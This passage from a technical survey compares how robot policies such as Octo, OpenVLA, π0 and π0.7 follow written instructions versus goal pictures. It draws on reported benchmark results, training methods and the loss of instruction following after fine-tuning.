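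The same gap showed up in later models. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several policies in simulation, including the later VLA π0, and recorded both whether the gripper came close to the correct object and whether the robot completed the task. When π0 had to move objects missing from its fine-tuning data, the gripper came close to the right one in 93.8% of trials, but the robot completed the task in only 49.3%. The first measure is lenient, since the gripper needs to come near the object only once, but finding the object was still clearly the easier part of the task.

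*RT-Trajectory* (2023) reports that language-conditioned policies struggled with unfamiliar instructions even when the necessary motions had appeared in training, so missing motor skill is not the whole explanation. On tasks outside the training instructions, such as picking something up from a chair, RT-1 succeeded in 16.7% of trials and RT-2 in 11.1%, so web pretraining brought no visible benefit. A version of RT-1 that received a picture of the desired result reached 26%. Policies that received a drawn sketch of the gripper's path reached 50% with flat sketches and 67% with sketches that also indicated height.

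RT-2's web training included many captioned pictures, which are good for learning what an octopus toy or a celebrity looks like. Captions do not specify how far or in what direction an arm should move, so RT-2 had to learn which movements go with which verbs almost entirely from its robot data, which contained no more verbs than RT-1's.

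## Octo: one policy told its task by a sentence or by a goal picture

Octo is an open-source robot policy that researchers at UC Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind released in May 2024. A user can specify its task with a written instruction or with a goal picture, an image of how the scene should look when the task is done. Since a goal picture shows a state to reach, it is close to what Schaul and colleagues meant by a goal. Octo uses the same weights for both inputs, so it allows a direct comparison between a sentence and an input much more like a goal.

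In *Octo* (2024), Ghosh, Walke and colleagues describe two versions of the policy, with 27 million and 93 million parameters. Unlike RT-2, neither is built from a vision-language model. Octo still performed about as well on familiar tasks as RT-2-X, which has 55 billion parameters.

### From a task to an action

Octo turns all its inputs into vectors called tokens. T5-base, a pretrained language encoder, converts the instruction into 16 tokens. Goal pictures and camera images pass through a few convolutional layers and become one token per image patch, 256 for the main camera. The task tokens come first in the sequence, followed by the tokens for the two latest observations.

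In a transformer, each token takes in information from other tokens through attention, and Octo uses masks to control which ones. Observation tokens can attend to the task and to observations from the same or earlier moments, so image patches can attend to separate parts of the instruction, which RT-1's design does not allow. A mask also hides any missing input. Octo adds "readout" tokens, which attend to the task and the observations to gather what the robot needs for its next action. No other input attends to the readout tokens, so they don't affect the rest of the computation. This design lets another laboratory add a camera or a different arm and keep the pretrained weights.

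The readout tokens yield a vector e that summarises the task and the scene. A small network called the diffusion head then generates the next several actions by starting from random numbers and removing noise over 20 steps:

xₖ₋₁ = α(xₖ − γ ε(xₖ, e, k) + η).

Here xₖ is the noisy action sequence with k steps left, ε is the network's estimate of the noise in it, η is a little fresh noise, and α and γ set the size of each step. During training, the network receives demonstrators' actions with noise added and learns to recover the originals, so the method is still behaviour cloning.

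Like RT-1's bins, diffusion can represent several good routes around an obstacle, but its actions are not limited to 256 values. In 40 trials with the smaller Octo, the diffusion head succeeded 83% of the time. A version that minimised squared error succeeded 35% of the time and often moved too hesitantly. A version with bins succeeded 18% of the time and often missed the grasp.

### Training on either input

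Octo learned from about 800,000 recordings in 25 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, which pools robot data from many laboratories. Only 56% of this data has language labels. Goal pictures need no annotators, because hindsight relabelling can use a random later frame of the same recording as the goal.

When a recording has both a sentence and a goal picture, the training procedure randomly blanks out one of them. When a recording has no sentence, Octo always gets the picture. If the recordings with sentences were split evenly, Octo would have trained with pictures 72% of the time and with sentences 28% of the time.

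The inputs also differ in how closely they relate to the next action. A random later frame may show the arm in mid-air with a carrot in its gripper, and a frame from half a second ahead almost reveals the next movement. The sentence stays the same throughout the recording.

Octo's training objective does not require the sentence "put the carrot on the plate" and a picture of the carrot on the plate to produce similar vectors inside the network. So Octo could in principle learn one policy for sentences and another for pictures, with few internal steps in common.

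### The gap between pictures and sentences

Ghosh and colleagues compared sentences with goal pictures on a WidowX, a small tabletop arm. The tasks given by sentence were to put a carrot on a plate and an eggplant in a pot, with ten trials each. Octo's success rate was 25% higher with goal pictures. If that means percentage points, the difference is only five successes in 20 trials.

The paper's first explanation is that a picture contains more information about how to achieve the task. Its second is that too little of the training data had language labels. The researchers also tried a larger language encoder and fine-tuned the last layers of the existing one. Neither helped, which they attribute to a lack of rich and varied annotations.

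In a later test, Octo again did better with pictures on average, but the gap varied widely between tasks. In *Temporal Representation Alignment*, Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave a newer release of Octo 13 tasks, each as a sentence and as a picture. Most tasks required several steps, such as putting two kinds of food in a bowl. On average, Octo succeeded in 26% of trials with sentences and 40% with pictures. Half of this difference came from a single task, putting a mushroom in a drawer, where Octo scored 0% with the sentence and 90% with the picture. On "corn on plate then sushi in pot", it scored 60% with the sentence and 0% with the picture, perhaps because a picture of the final scene does not show the order of the steps. Judging by the scores, each task probably had only five or ten trials, so results for single tasks are rough.

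The mushroom result still shows that the network had a behaviour that the sentence did not bring out. The same weights could put the mushroom in the drawer, so missing motor skill does not explain the failure.

Testing whether missing labels cause the gap requires a policy whose training data has every kind of label. *MUTEX* (Shah, Martín Martín and Zhu, 2023) trained such a policy, with text, speech, pictures and video for every task. In simulation, across 100 tasks and 6,000 trials for each kind of input, it succeeded on 61.6% with a goal picture and 50.1% with a written goal. With both, it succeeded on 59.2%, so the text added nothing to the picture. Since no labels were missing, the gap between pictures and text supports the idea that pictures carry extra information. But on a real robot, in 50 trials each, the policy succeeded on 62% with a goal picture and 64% with a written goal.

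### Matching sentences to changes in the scene

One way to deal with a shortage of language labels is to train one policy on both sentences and goal pictures, as Lynch and Sermanet did. In *Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (GRIF), Myers, He and colleagues (2023) added a training objective that makes the representations of matching sentences and pictures similar.

GRIF does not match the sentence to the goal picture alone. "Move the pan to the left" describes a change, and a picture of the pan in its final place doesn't show where the pan was before. So one encoder, f, turns the instruction ℓ into a vector, and another, h, turns the starting image s₀ and the goal image g together into a vector. Training minimises

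−log [ exp(C/τ) / (exp(C/τ) + Σᵢ exp(Cᵢ/τ)) ],

where C is the cosine similarity of f(ℓ) and h(s₀, g) when all three come from the same recording. Each Cᵢ is the similarity between the same sentence and the images of some other recording, and τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest mismatches. A mirror-image term compares one pair of images with many sentences. Both encoders start from CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, which the researchers altered to accept two images at once.

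If all the mismatched examples came from other scenes, the encoders could find the right match from the objects present alone. The researchers therefore included many recordings from the same scene in each batch, so that the encoders also had to distinguish between tasks.

After this stage, a single policy learned by behaviour cloning from 7,000 labelled and 47,000 unlabelled recordings. The test used 15 instructions absent from the labelled data, such as "place the knife in front of the microwave". GRIF averaged 81%, compared with 30% for Lynch and Sermanet's method and 45% for one based on BC-Z. A policy that learned only from the labelled recordings scored 0%. The sentences were new, but the unlabelled recordings may have contained some of the behaviours, so the test provides little evidence about whether a sentence can produce a new behaviour.

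Matching sentences to changes also worked better than matching them to end states. In the scene with eight of the tasks, the full version of GRIF averaged 74%, compared with 41% when h received only the goal image.

GRIF did less well on the 13 tasks from the later Octo test, scoring 20% with sentences and 18% with pictures. Myers and colleagues then added a loss that also pulls together the vectors for earlier and later moments of the same recording. With this addition, the policy reached 78% with sentences and 72% with pictures. It did slightly better with sentences on tasks where Octo had done better with pictures, which suggests that sentences are not always the weaker input. Its training data had more language annotations than recordings, so the result fits the view that Octo's gap came largely from Octo's training.

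### What a picture fixes and a sentence leaves open

For the instruction "put the spoon to the left of the fork", a photograph of the result specifies the distance between the spoon and the fork, the spoon's angle, the position of an unrelated cup, the lighting and often the pose of the robot's arm. The sentence leaves all of this open. Some of these omissions are a problem, because the user may have wanted the spoon two centimetres from the fork. Others are deliberate, because the user usually doesn't care where the cup is.

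In *RT-Sketch*, Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024) measured both effects with two robots that learned from the same 80,000 recordings. One was RT-1, which received its task as a sentence, and the other had almost the same network but received a goal picture. They tested each skill in 15 scenarios. Position error is the distance in pixels between where objects ended up and where they were in a reference image. "Retrying" is the share of trials in which the robot regrasped and rearranged objects excessively.

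| Skill | Error, sentence | Error, picture | Retrying, sentence | Retrying, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 5.4 | 3.9 | 0% | 33% |
| Pick from a drawer | 5.7 | 4.7 | 0% | 20% |
| Open a drawer | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0% | 7% |
| Close a drawer | 2.7 | 3.7 | 0% | 7% |
| Knock an object over | 7.4 | 5.6 | 0% | 40% |
| Stand an object upright | 7.8 | 4.2 | 6% | 27% |

The goal picture made placement more precise in four of the six skills, but it also led the robot to keep correcting small details, sometimes until it knocked things off the table. With five to nine irrelevant objects added to the counter, retrying rose to 67%, and the robot often picked up the wrong object and put it down again.

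The low error for standing objects upright is misleading because the picture-driven robot tended to put a can in the right place but leave it lying on its side. RT-1 placed the can less accurately but stood it up. The word "upright" specifies the one feature that matters, which is only one difference among many in a photograph.

Sentences fail when they leave out something the robot needs. RT-1 did badly on "move apple near orange" when there were several oranges, and it often tried to pick up any object the sentence mentioned. Line drawings partly avoided both problems. They show positions but can omit irrelevant objects, and the researchers also left out the arm. For similar reasons, *Correspondence-Oriented Imitation Learning* (Cao, Bhaumik and colleagues, 2025) specifies a task by the intended paths of a few points on the objects. Other developers combine inputs. For example, *Open-HumanWAM*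 (2026) describes a policy that receives both an instruction and an image of the desired scene.

### Why this does not show that the sentence is a goal

The comparison somewhat supports reading an instruction as a goal to achieve. With suitable training, a sentence can replace a picture of the result with little or no loss of performance, and GRIF worked best when its training tied each sentence to a change in the world. Policies also seem to respond to the relevant part of a goal picture. In *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026) tested two fixed policies in simulation with goal pictures from nine image generators. The policies' success closely tracked whether the pictures showed the right object in the right final state, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. How realistic the pictures looked made almost no difference.

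However, a picture can also act as a prompt or trigger a trained behaviour. In a familiar scene, a picture of a mushroom in a drawer might simply select the routine for putting things in drawers.

Either goal-seeking or cloning could explain the excessive retrying, in which the robot kept working until the scene matched the picture. In training, the goal picture was the demonstration's final camera image, so any mismatch resembled the middle of a demonstration, when the right thing to do was to keep moving.

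Most of these tests moved objects around or combined known steps, so they cannot show which of the three readings is right. If Octo passed a harder test with pictures, researchers would still have to repeat it with sentences, because the mushroom trials show that success with one input does not guarantee success with the other.

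## OpenVLA: instruction following before and after fine-tuning

Researchers at Stanford, UC Berkeley, the Toyota Research Institute and several other organisations released OpenVLA, a robot policy, in June 2024. It largely follows RT-2's design, but its developers published the weights, code and training data. Sa and colleagues call it the first fully open-source VLA with 7 billion parameters, and *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that many later systems build on it. Users typically fine-tune it, or train it further, on a small set of demonstrations from their own robot. OpenVLA followed instructions well as released, but one fine-tuned version chose among three named objects no better than chance.

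### Two vision encoders and a language model

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes a policy built from Prismatic-7B, an open vision-language model with two vision encoders. Both encoders divide the camera image into 256 patches and output a vector for each. SigLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, mainly helps to identify things, while DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone, adds finer spatial detail. OpenVLA joins the two vectors for each patch, and a small network converts the result into input for the language model Llama 2, which processes it together with the instruction.

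OpenVLA outputs seven action tokens for the gripper's movement, rotation and opening. As in RT-2, each token identifies one of 256 bins. RT-2's bins covered the full range of recorded movements, so a few extreme movements could make every bin coarser. OpenVLA's bins instead cover only the 1st to 99th percentiles of those movements.

OpenVLA learned by behaviour cloning from 970,000 recordings in Open X-Embodiment, the collection that Octo also used. Training took 14 days on 64 GPUs and made 27 passes through the data, whereas language model training usually makes one or two. Unlike RT-2's developers, OpenVLA's developers did not mix in web data at this stage.

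The choice of vision-language model affected how well the robot picked the right object. In early trials, policies built on LLaVA and IDEFICS-1 did about equally well with a single object in the scene. With several objects, the LLaVA policy's success rate was 35 percentage points higher than the IDEFICS-1 policy's. A policy built on Prismatic beat the LLaVA policy by roughly 10 points in both kinds of trial.

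### Choosing between two objects

The main tests used a WidowX arm at a toy sink, with 17 tasks and ten trials of each. Four categories of task involved something unfamiliar: the appearance of the scene, the position of objects, their size and shape, or the objects and instructions themselves. In a fifth category, language grounding, several objects were present and only the instruction specified which one to take.

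| Category (number of trials) | Octo | RT-2-X | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance (50) | 29% | 52% | 87% |
| Position (20) | 8% | 55% | 60% |
| Size and shape (30) | 20% | 27% | 77% |
| New objects and instructions (40) | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Language grounding (30) | 40% | 85% | 90% |
| All (170) | 20% | 51% | 71% |

In each pair of language-grounding trials, the researchers asked for one object, then restored the same starting arrangement and asked for the other. A policy that ignored the instruction and went for the same object both times could score at most 50%. OpenVLA and RT-2-X scored higher, so the instruction clearly affected what they did.

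The scores include half a point for moving towards the right object without finishing the task. OpenVLA's 27 points therefore mean that it chose the right object in at least 27 of the 30 trials. Octo's 12 points (40%) could reflect anywhere from 12 to 24 correct choices, so its score does not show how many of its failures came from choosing the wrong object and how many from handling the right one badly. The researchers did observe that it often went for the wrong object.

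One of the three grounding tasks also went against what was usually done at this sink. Training recordings from the sink show an eggplant being put into a pot, but none include the red bottle that stood beside the eggplant in the test. OpenVLA scored 7.5 out of 10 across five requests for the eggplant and five for the bottle, so it was not simply repeating the familiar task. Even with full marks for the eggplant, it must have moved towards the bottle in at least three of the five bottle trials.

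OpenVLA also did not learn to choose objects by name from those recordings. In all of them, the gripper started directly above the object the demonstrator was about to move, so a policy could predict the movement without using the instruction. In the grounding trials, the gripper started elsewhere. OpenVLA must have learned to use the object's name from other recordings, its vision-language pretraining, or both.

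A version of OpenVLA trained only on BridgeData V2, the WidowX dataset that includes the sink recordings, averaged 46% over eight tasks, compared with 76% for the full model. The BridgeData-only version still scored 8 out of 10 on the eggplant-or-bottle task. These results suggest that the extra variety of robots and scenes improved handling in unfamiliar conditions but did not visibly improve the choice of object, at least in these ten trials.

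OpenVLA's overall lead over RT-2-X is partly due to a fault in RT-2-X's training data. Every WidowX demonstration began with an action of all zeros, and RT-2-X, which had learned from these, often froze. The zeros were removed from OpenVLA's training data, but RT-2-X couldn't be retrained, so in the WidowX trials it always used its second most likely action. On Google's robot, where this workaround wasn't used, OpenVLA succeeded in 85% of 60 trials and RT-2-X in 78%, a difference within the margin of error.

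### Fine-tuning against training from scratch

The developers next fine-tuned OpenVLA on 10 to 150 demonstrations per task with a Franka arm. They compared it with Diffusion Policy, which was trained from scratch on each task and, like Octo, generates actions by removing noise. They also fine-tuned Octo and a version of OpenVLA without the robot pretraining.

Three tasks each had a single instruction, such as "put carrot in bowl". In the other three, the robot had to move, knock over or cover whichever of three objects the instruction named. The table shows the average result for the three tasks of each type. "Changed" means unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or positions.

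| Tasks and conditions | Diffusion Policy | Octo | OpenVLA, no robot pretraining | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One instruction, familiar | 97% | 27% | 55% | 73% |
| One instruction, changed | 50% | 7% | 20% | 60% |
| Several instructions, familiar | 25% | 72% | 42% | 67% |
| Several instructions, changed | 14% | 44% | 47% | 64% |

Diffusion Policy was clearly best at the narrow tasks in familiar conditions. In those tasks the instruction never changes, so a policy can ignore it and only needs to move well. With three objects to choose from, Diffusion Policy scored below 33%, the expected result of choosing at random and handling the objects perfectly.

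OpenVLA had the best average, but Octo did slightly better on tasks with several instructions in familiar conditions, despite being far smaller and not being built from a vision-language model. Without robot pretraining, OpenVLA scored 25 points lower on the same tasks. Pretraining that connects sentences with movements therefore seems to help a policy learn new instructions from few demonstrations.

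The developers also fine-tuned OpenVLA with LoRA, a method that trained only 1.4% as many parameters as full fine-tuning. It matched full fine-tuning in 33 trials, with a success rate of 68% compared with 70%. LoRA took 10 to 15 hours on a single GPU, which made it practical for small laboratories to fine-tune OpenVLA.

### Faster control and chance-level choices

OpenVLA was too slow for many robots. It generated about four actions a second, whereas two-armed robots often need 25 to 50. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) introduced a fine-tuning method that speeds up action generation, producing a policy called OpenVLA-OFT.

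They replaced the action tokens with decimal numbers and had the network output all of them in one pass. On their two-armed robot, each pass outputs the next 25 positions of 14 joints, or 350 numbers. The network is still trained by behaviour cloning, which here means minimising the average absolute difference between its numbers and the demonstrator's.

On LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, the change raised OpenVLA's average success rate from 76.5% to 95.3% and let the model produce actions 26 times as fast. Adding a second camera and readings of the robot's joints raised the success rate to 97.1%.

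The real robot was an ALOHA, which has two arms, a camera above the table and a camera on each wrist. Two of its tasks depended on the instruction, which named one of three foods. In one task, the robot moved a bowl to the centre of the table, picked up a spoon and scooped raisins, pretzels, or almonds with green M&Ms into the bowl. In the other, it opened a pot, put in a green pepper, a red pepper or a piece of yellow corn, and closed the pot. A robot that chose at random would pick the right food a third of the time.

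Kim and colleagues tested the policy with and without FiLM, which RT-1 uses to adjust its visual features based on the instruction. The table shows how often each policy approached the food named in the instruction.

| Policy | Scooping (12 trials) | Pot (24 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT without FiLM | 33% | 33% |
| OpenVLA-OFT with FiLM | 100% | 79% |
| π0, fine-tuned | 100% | 54% |
| RDT-1B, fine-tuned | 75% | 58% |
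| ACT, from scratch | 92% | 33% |
| Diffusion Policy, from scratch | 92% | 38% |

Without FiLM, OpenVLA-OFT chose the correct target at exactly the chance rate in both tasks. Its movements were fine up to that point. In the scooping task, it positioned the bowl in all 12 trials and grasped the spoon in 11, but went to the right container in only 4. With FiLM, it completed the scooping task perfectly, and its average score for the whole sequence in the pot task rose from 32 to 51 out of 100. Wear on the robot and shifted cameras had lowered every policy's performance in the pot task, according to the project page for *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*.

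Kim and colleagues suspect that the policy relied on spurious correlations in the images, especially those from the wrist cameras. They also point out that the instruction may matter only briefly. In a 36-second scooping demonstration, the name of the food determines where the robot moves the spoon after picking it up. Once the spoon is moving towards the pretzels, the images are probably enough to predict the next action. A policy can therefore have a low training error over the whole demonstration and still get wrong the one decision that depends on the instruction.

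The researchers doubled and then quadrupled the number of demonstrations for the pot task, eventually collecting 300, but language following improved only slightly.

FiLM made a large difference for OpenVLA-OFT, but it does not guarantee that a policy will follow instructions. ACT, a small policy trained from scratch, also used FiLM and still chose at chance in the pot task. In OpenVLA-OFT, FiLM also added 456 million trainable parameters, more than half of the total. The researchers did not test a version that had as many extra parameters without giving the instruction another route into the model, so the comparison does not strictly separate the effect of that route from the effect of the added parameters. FiLM worked when it adjusted each visual feature across the whole image, but adjusting each image patch separately led to poor language following.

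### What caused the loss

The ALOHA trials show poor instruction following after fine-tuning, but there is no earlier score to compare it with. OpenVLA had never controlled two arms, so it couldn't attempt these tasks without fine-tuning. The experiment introduced the second arm, extra cameras, a new form of action and a relatively small set of demonstrations all at once, and Kim and colleagues say the cause of the poor instruction following remains unclear.

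The change to continuous actions alone is unlikely to make a policy stop following instructions. When Kim and colleagues applied the same method without FiLM to about 50,000 WidowX recordings, the policy scored 90% and 75% on two of the paired grounding tasks, compared with 85% and 90% for the original OpenVLA. OpenVLA had already been trained on this robot and dataset, which may have helped preserve its ability to follow instructions.

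They also judged that OpenVLA-OFT followed language well in LIBERO, where FiLM made almost no difference. But *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that the model's score on one group of LIBERO tasks hardly changed when the instruction was blank. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), it returned to the scene's usual target despite a new request. A policy can therefore score well on familiar tasks by relying on the scene instead of the instruction. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) notes more generally that fine-tuning for benchmarks can raise task scores while making the policy less sensitive to the instruction.

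Experiments on π0.5, a later VLA, provide more direct evidence that fine-tuning itself can cause the loss. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports that π0.5 became worse at following other instructions after fine-tuning on 30 demonstrations of "Pick up the green cube". Training on requests for both red and green cubes preserved more of this ability. Using 15 demonstrations of each colour was less effective when each scene contained only one cube, which let the robot tell what to pick up without reading the colour.

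So it helps if the demonstrations require the instruction, but this protected only part of what π0.5 could do. The policy trained on both colours was better at following instructions about what to pick up, but its success at following instructions to place the object after grasping it fell from 25% to 0%. None of the new demonstrations had involved placing anything. Requiring the instruction is also not always enough, since the ALOHA demonstrations required it too, because the same table could go with any of three requests.

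Some of the loss may happen before a user fine-tunes the model, when a vision-language model first learns from robot data. *Actions as Language* attributes this earlier loss to robot recordings being so unlike the model's original training data. *APT* (2026) attributes part of the problem to an imbalance between images and sentences in robot data, which encourages a policy to rely on vision. It first trains the action-generating part of the network on images and movements, then introduces language.

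Other remedies change the fine-tuning process. The Qwen team mixed some of the original robot data back in. Zhang and Bisk (2026), in *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used a training method that favours weights whose error stays low when they change slightly. With the same demonstrations and network design, this method improved instruction following by over 55% across several benchmarks, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning had lost an ability it could have kept with the same demonstrations.

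## π0 to π0.7: from a short command to a prompt with several parts

Like OpenVLA, π0 receives its task as one short sentence. It was the first general-purpose policy from Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, which released π0 in October 2024, π0.5 in April 2025 and π0.7 in April 2026. The prompt for π0.7 can also specify the next step, how fast and how well the robot should work, and how the scene should look a few seconds later. Together, the developers' tests of these models touch on all five kinds of novel instruction, although the developers say they can't be sure how new some of the requests were.

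### How π0 turns noise into movement

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) starts from PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and adds an "action expert", a smaller set of weights with 300 million parameters and no pretraining. PaliGemma's weights process the camera images and the instruction. The action expert processes the robot's joint positions and the movements being generated, and uses attention to draw on the images and the instruction. It outputs a chunk of 50 actions, which lasts one second on a robot that takes 50 actions a second.

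π0 generates each chunk by flow matching, which moves random noise step by step towards a plausible sequence of actions. In training, the software mixes a demonstrator's chunk A with random noise ε:

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε.

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is exactly what the demonstrator did. The network receives the mixture together with the images, the instruction and the joint positions, and learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstrated actions. (The paper prints this difference the other way round, which does not fit its own rule for generating actions.) To act, the robot starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps of the form

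A_(τ+0.1) = A_τ + 0.1 v(A_τ, o),

where v is the network's prediction and o stands for the images, instruction and joint positions. Only the action expert has to repeat its work at each step, so π0 is fast enough for delicate jobs such as folding laundry.

Different starting noise can lead to different movements, so π0, like Octo, can represent several good routes around an obstacle. π0 is still trained by behaviour cloning, with no reward for folding the laundry.

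The recordings totaled more than 10,000 hours and covered seven robot setups and 68 broadly defined tasks. One task, "bussing", covers clearing all sorts of dishes and trash from a table. Many recordings were labeled with both a name for the whole task and a short description of each segment of about two seconds, so the same stretch of video could teach π0 to respond to both "bus the table" and "pick up the napkin".

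### Commands from a person or from another model

To test how well π0 follows language, Black and colleagues fine-tuned it for three jobs: clearing a table, setting a table and packing groceries. In some trials, the robot received only the overall command, such as "bag the groceries". In others, a human expert gave it a command for each step, naming an object to pick up and a place to put it. In a third set, a separate vision-language model gave the step-by-step commands, much as the language model does in SayCan.

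Over ten trials per job, π0 performed best with the human expert's commands. Commands from the other model also helped, but less. The researchers repeated the trials with π0-small, a 470-million-parameter policy that does not start from a vision-language model. It followed commands less accurately, and the expert's commands did not improve its performance overall. The comparison suggests that vision-language pretraining helps a policy follow instructions, but Black and colleagues acknowledge that π0-small's size may also explain the difference.

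Detailed commands can only help a policy that follows them, so π0's improvement is good evidence that the words affected its behaviour. The improvement also shows that π0 needed someone else to choose the next step, at least some of the time. "Bag the groceries" already implies every step of the job, so an agent that could work out the steps from the desired result would have had less use for an expert. The commands for single steps had the same form as the labels in π0's fine-tuning data, so these trials give little evidence of how well it would follow novel instructions.

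### π0.5 writes its next step and then acts on it

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, moved the choice of the next step into the policy itself. Given images o and a request ℓ, the network first writes a subtask ℓ̂ and then generates a chunk of actions a:

π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ).

If the request is "clean the bedroom", the subtask might be "pick up the pillow". The movements then depend on the images and that subtask, and the request affects them only through the subtask. The network writes a new subtask less often than it generates new movements.

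π0.5 therefore handles a request in two steps that require different abilities. To turn "clean the bedroom" into "pick up the pillow", the network has to infer what a person would do next in this room, which is close to how a language model responds to a prompt. It then has to turn this short, familiar type of command into a movement, which is the same problem RT-1 had.

The network learned to write subtasks from recordings that annotators had divided into steps. It also learned from sessions in which experts steered the robot with language alone, choosing each command in turn for an already trained policy to carry out. These sessions supplied only about 11% of the subtask examples for mobile robots, but performance dropped markedly without them.

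Black and colleagues compared several ways of choosing subtasks, always with π0.5 generating the movements. π0.5's own subtasks worked best, even better than a human expert's. GPT-4, which had to choose from a list of common labels, did worst. One likely reason is that π0.5 had learned which commands lead to good movements, whereas GPT-4 had never trained on robot data.

The second-best version in this comparison had learned to predict subtasks in training, but at run time it received only the overall request and wrote no subtasks. A version never trained on subtasks did much worse. Much of the benefit therefore came from training on subtasks, and writing the subtask down before acting added less.

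### New homes and unfamiliar objects

The developers tested π0.5 on two-armed wheeled robots in three real homes that were not in its training data. Given a request such as "place the dishes in the sink", the model chose the steps itself and worked for about two to five minutes per task. It consistently succeeded at putting dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. These tasks were all in the training data, so the trials tested familiar requests in new places.

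π0.5 learned from about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots in roughly 100 homes. These made up only 2.4% of the examples in its first phase of training, and the rest came from other robots, subtask labels and the web. Performance improved as the developers increased the number of locations from 3 to 104. With 104, the policy did about as well as a version that had also trained on the test homes.

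Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) reports a separate experiment on whether the model chose the right object, including results for versions that lacked part of the training data. The robot faced five objects and had to put the requested one in a drawer or a sink. The researchers placed that object farther away than the others, so a policy that ignored the instruction would choose it at most about 20% of the time. Familiar types of object included scissors, tongs and a cutting board, and the unfamiliar types were a funnel, a pill bottle, a grill lighter, an ordinary lighter and safety goggles.

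| Training data | Familiar types: chosen / put away | Unfamiliar types: chosen / put away |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 86% / 83% | 94% / 94% |
| Without web data | 86% / 82% | 80% / 74% |
| Without laboratory recordings of various robots | 74% / 67% | 67% / 49% |
| Without recordings of fixed arms in other homes | 66% / 57% | 33% / 31% |

The full model scored higher with unfamiliar objects than with familiar ones, but the two sets contained different objects and half of the trials with familiar objects used a sink, so the higher score does not mean that novelty helped.

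Web data helped only with unfamiliar objects, which fits the evidence from RT-2. The recordings of fixed arms in other homes mattered far more. Without them, the policy chose the right unfamiliar object only 33% of the time, even though it had started from a vision-language model and trained on web data. Apparently, a network that has learned what a funnel looks like may still not reach for one on request unless it has also trained on data in which robots are asked for many different objects by name.

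The form of the actions in training also affected performance. Black and colleagues first trained π0.5 to output actions as tokens, as RT-2 does, and added flow matching only in the last phase. π0, which used flow matching throughout, was much worse than π0.5 at choosing the object. A version of π0 that also trained on action tokens came close to π0.5.

π0.5 still made odd mistakes, such as repeatedly opening and closing a drawer while putting things away. Its developers also note that it could handle only fairly simple requests, because its training labels were simple. Later tests, which moved objects or changed the request in a familiar scene, exposed more serious failures.

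### The parts of π0.7's prompt

In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) wanted to use recordings that robot researchers usually throw away, including failed and clumsy demonstrations and recordings of earlier models working on their own. Cloning them all in the ordinary way would teach a policy to reproduce a mixture of good and bad work. The researchers therefore described each recording in more detail, so that the policy could learn what a failure looks like without failing when someone asks for good work.

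π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters. It combines Google's vision-language model Gemma 3 with an action expert of 860 million parameters, and it can use up to six past images from each camera. Training still maximises log π(a | o, C), the log-probability of the recorded actions, but the instruction is now only one part of the context C.

| Part of the prompt | Example | What it describes in a training recording |
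|---|---|---|
| Task | "peel vegetables" | The whole job |
| Subtask | "pick up the peeler" | The current step |
| Speed | 8000 | The recording's length in time steps, to the nearest 500 |
| Quality | 5 | A score from 1 to 5 for how well the job went |
| Mistake | false | Whether the robot made an error in this segment, such as a missed grasp |
| Control mode | joint | Whether actions specify joint positions or gripper positions |
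| Subgoal images | Up to three camera views | How the scene looked a little later |

A speed of 8000 means 160 seconds on a robot that takes 50 actions a second. The researchers call speed, quality and the mistake flag "episode metadata".

The metadata is a form of hindsight relabelling. An annotator gave some work a quality score of 2 after watching the result, though no operator had set out to produce work of that quality. Users can then ask for the result they want. For most tasks, the researchers set quality to 5 and the mistake flag to false, and they chose a speed that only about 15% of the task's recordings had matched or beaten.

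π0.7 trains on prompts with parts randomly left out, so that it learns to work with any subset. The control mode is always present. Only 25% of the examples include subgoal images, and 30% of those have no subtask. Training removes all the metadata from 15% of examples and also drops each of the three metadata items 5% of the time. If these choices are independent, about 73% of examples contain all three.

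Subgoal images are rare in training because they make the prediction too easy. Given a picture of the scene a moment later, the policy mostly has to predict the movement that leads from the current frame to that one. Training on such examples goes faster, but a policy that always received them could predict movements well without learning much from the words.

### Strengthening the request for good work

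Since π0.7 has trained both with and without metadata, it can predict actions either way. Classifier-free guidance exploits the difference. As the action expert turns noise into actions, it follows the direction

∇ₐ log π(a | o, C) + β[∇ₐ log π(a | o, C) − ∇ₐ log π(a | o, C′)].

Here C is the full prompt, C′ is the prompt without the metadata, and ∇ₐ log π is the change to the actions a that would most increase their probability. The bracketed expression isolates the effect of the metadata, and β controls how much to exaggerate it. Ai and colleagues used β values of 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2.

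The result is roughly the same as choosing actions with a probability proportional to

π(a | o, C) × [π(a | o, C) / π(a | o, C′)]^β.

Suppose robots used a firm grip in 60% of the recordings rated quality 5 but in only 30% of all recordings, and a loose grip in the rest. A prompt that asks for quality 5 would produce a firm grip 60% of the time. Guidance with β = 1.7 would raise this to about 93%, because a firm grip is twice as common in recordings rated quality 5 as in all recordings.

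The researchers could apply guidance to any part of the prompt that training sometimes omits. In their experiments, they applied it to the metadata for tasks that need dexterity, which strengthened the request for fast and careful work without changing the choice of task.

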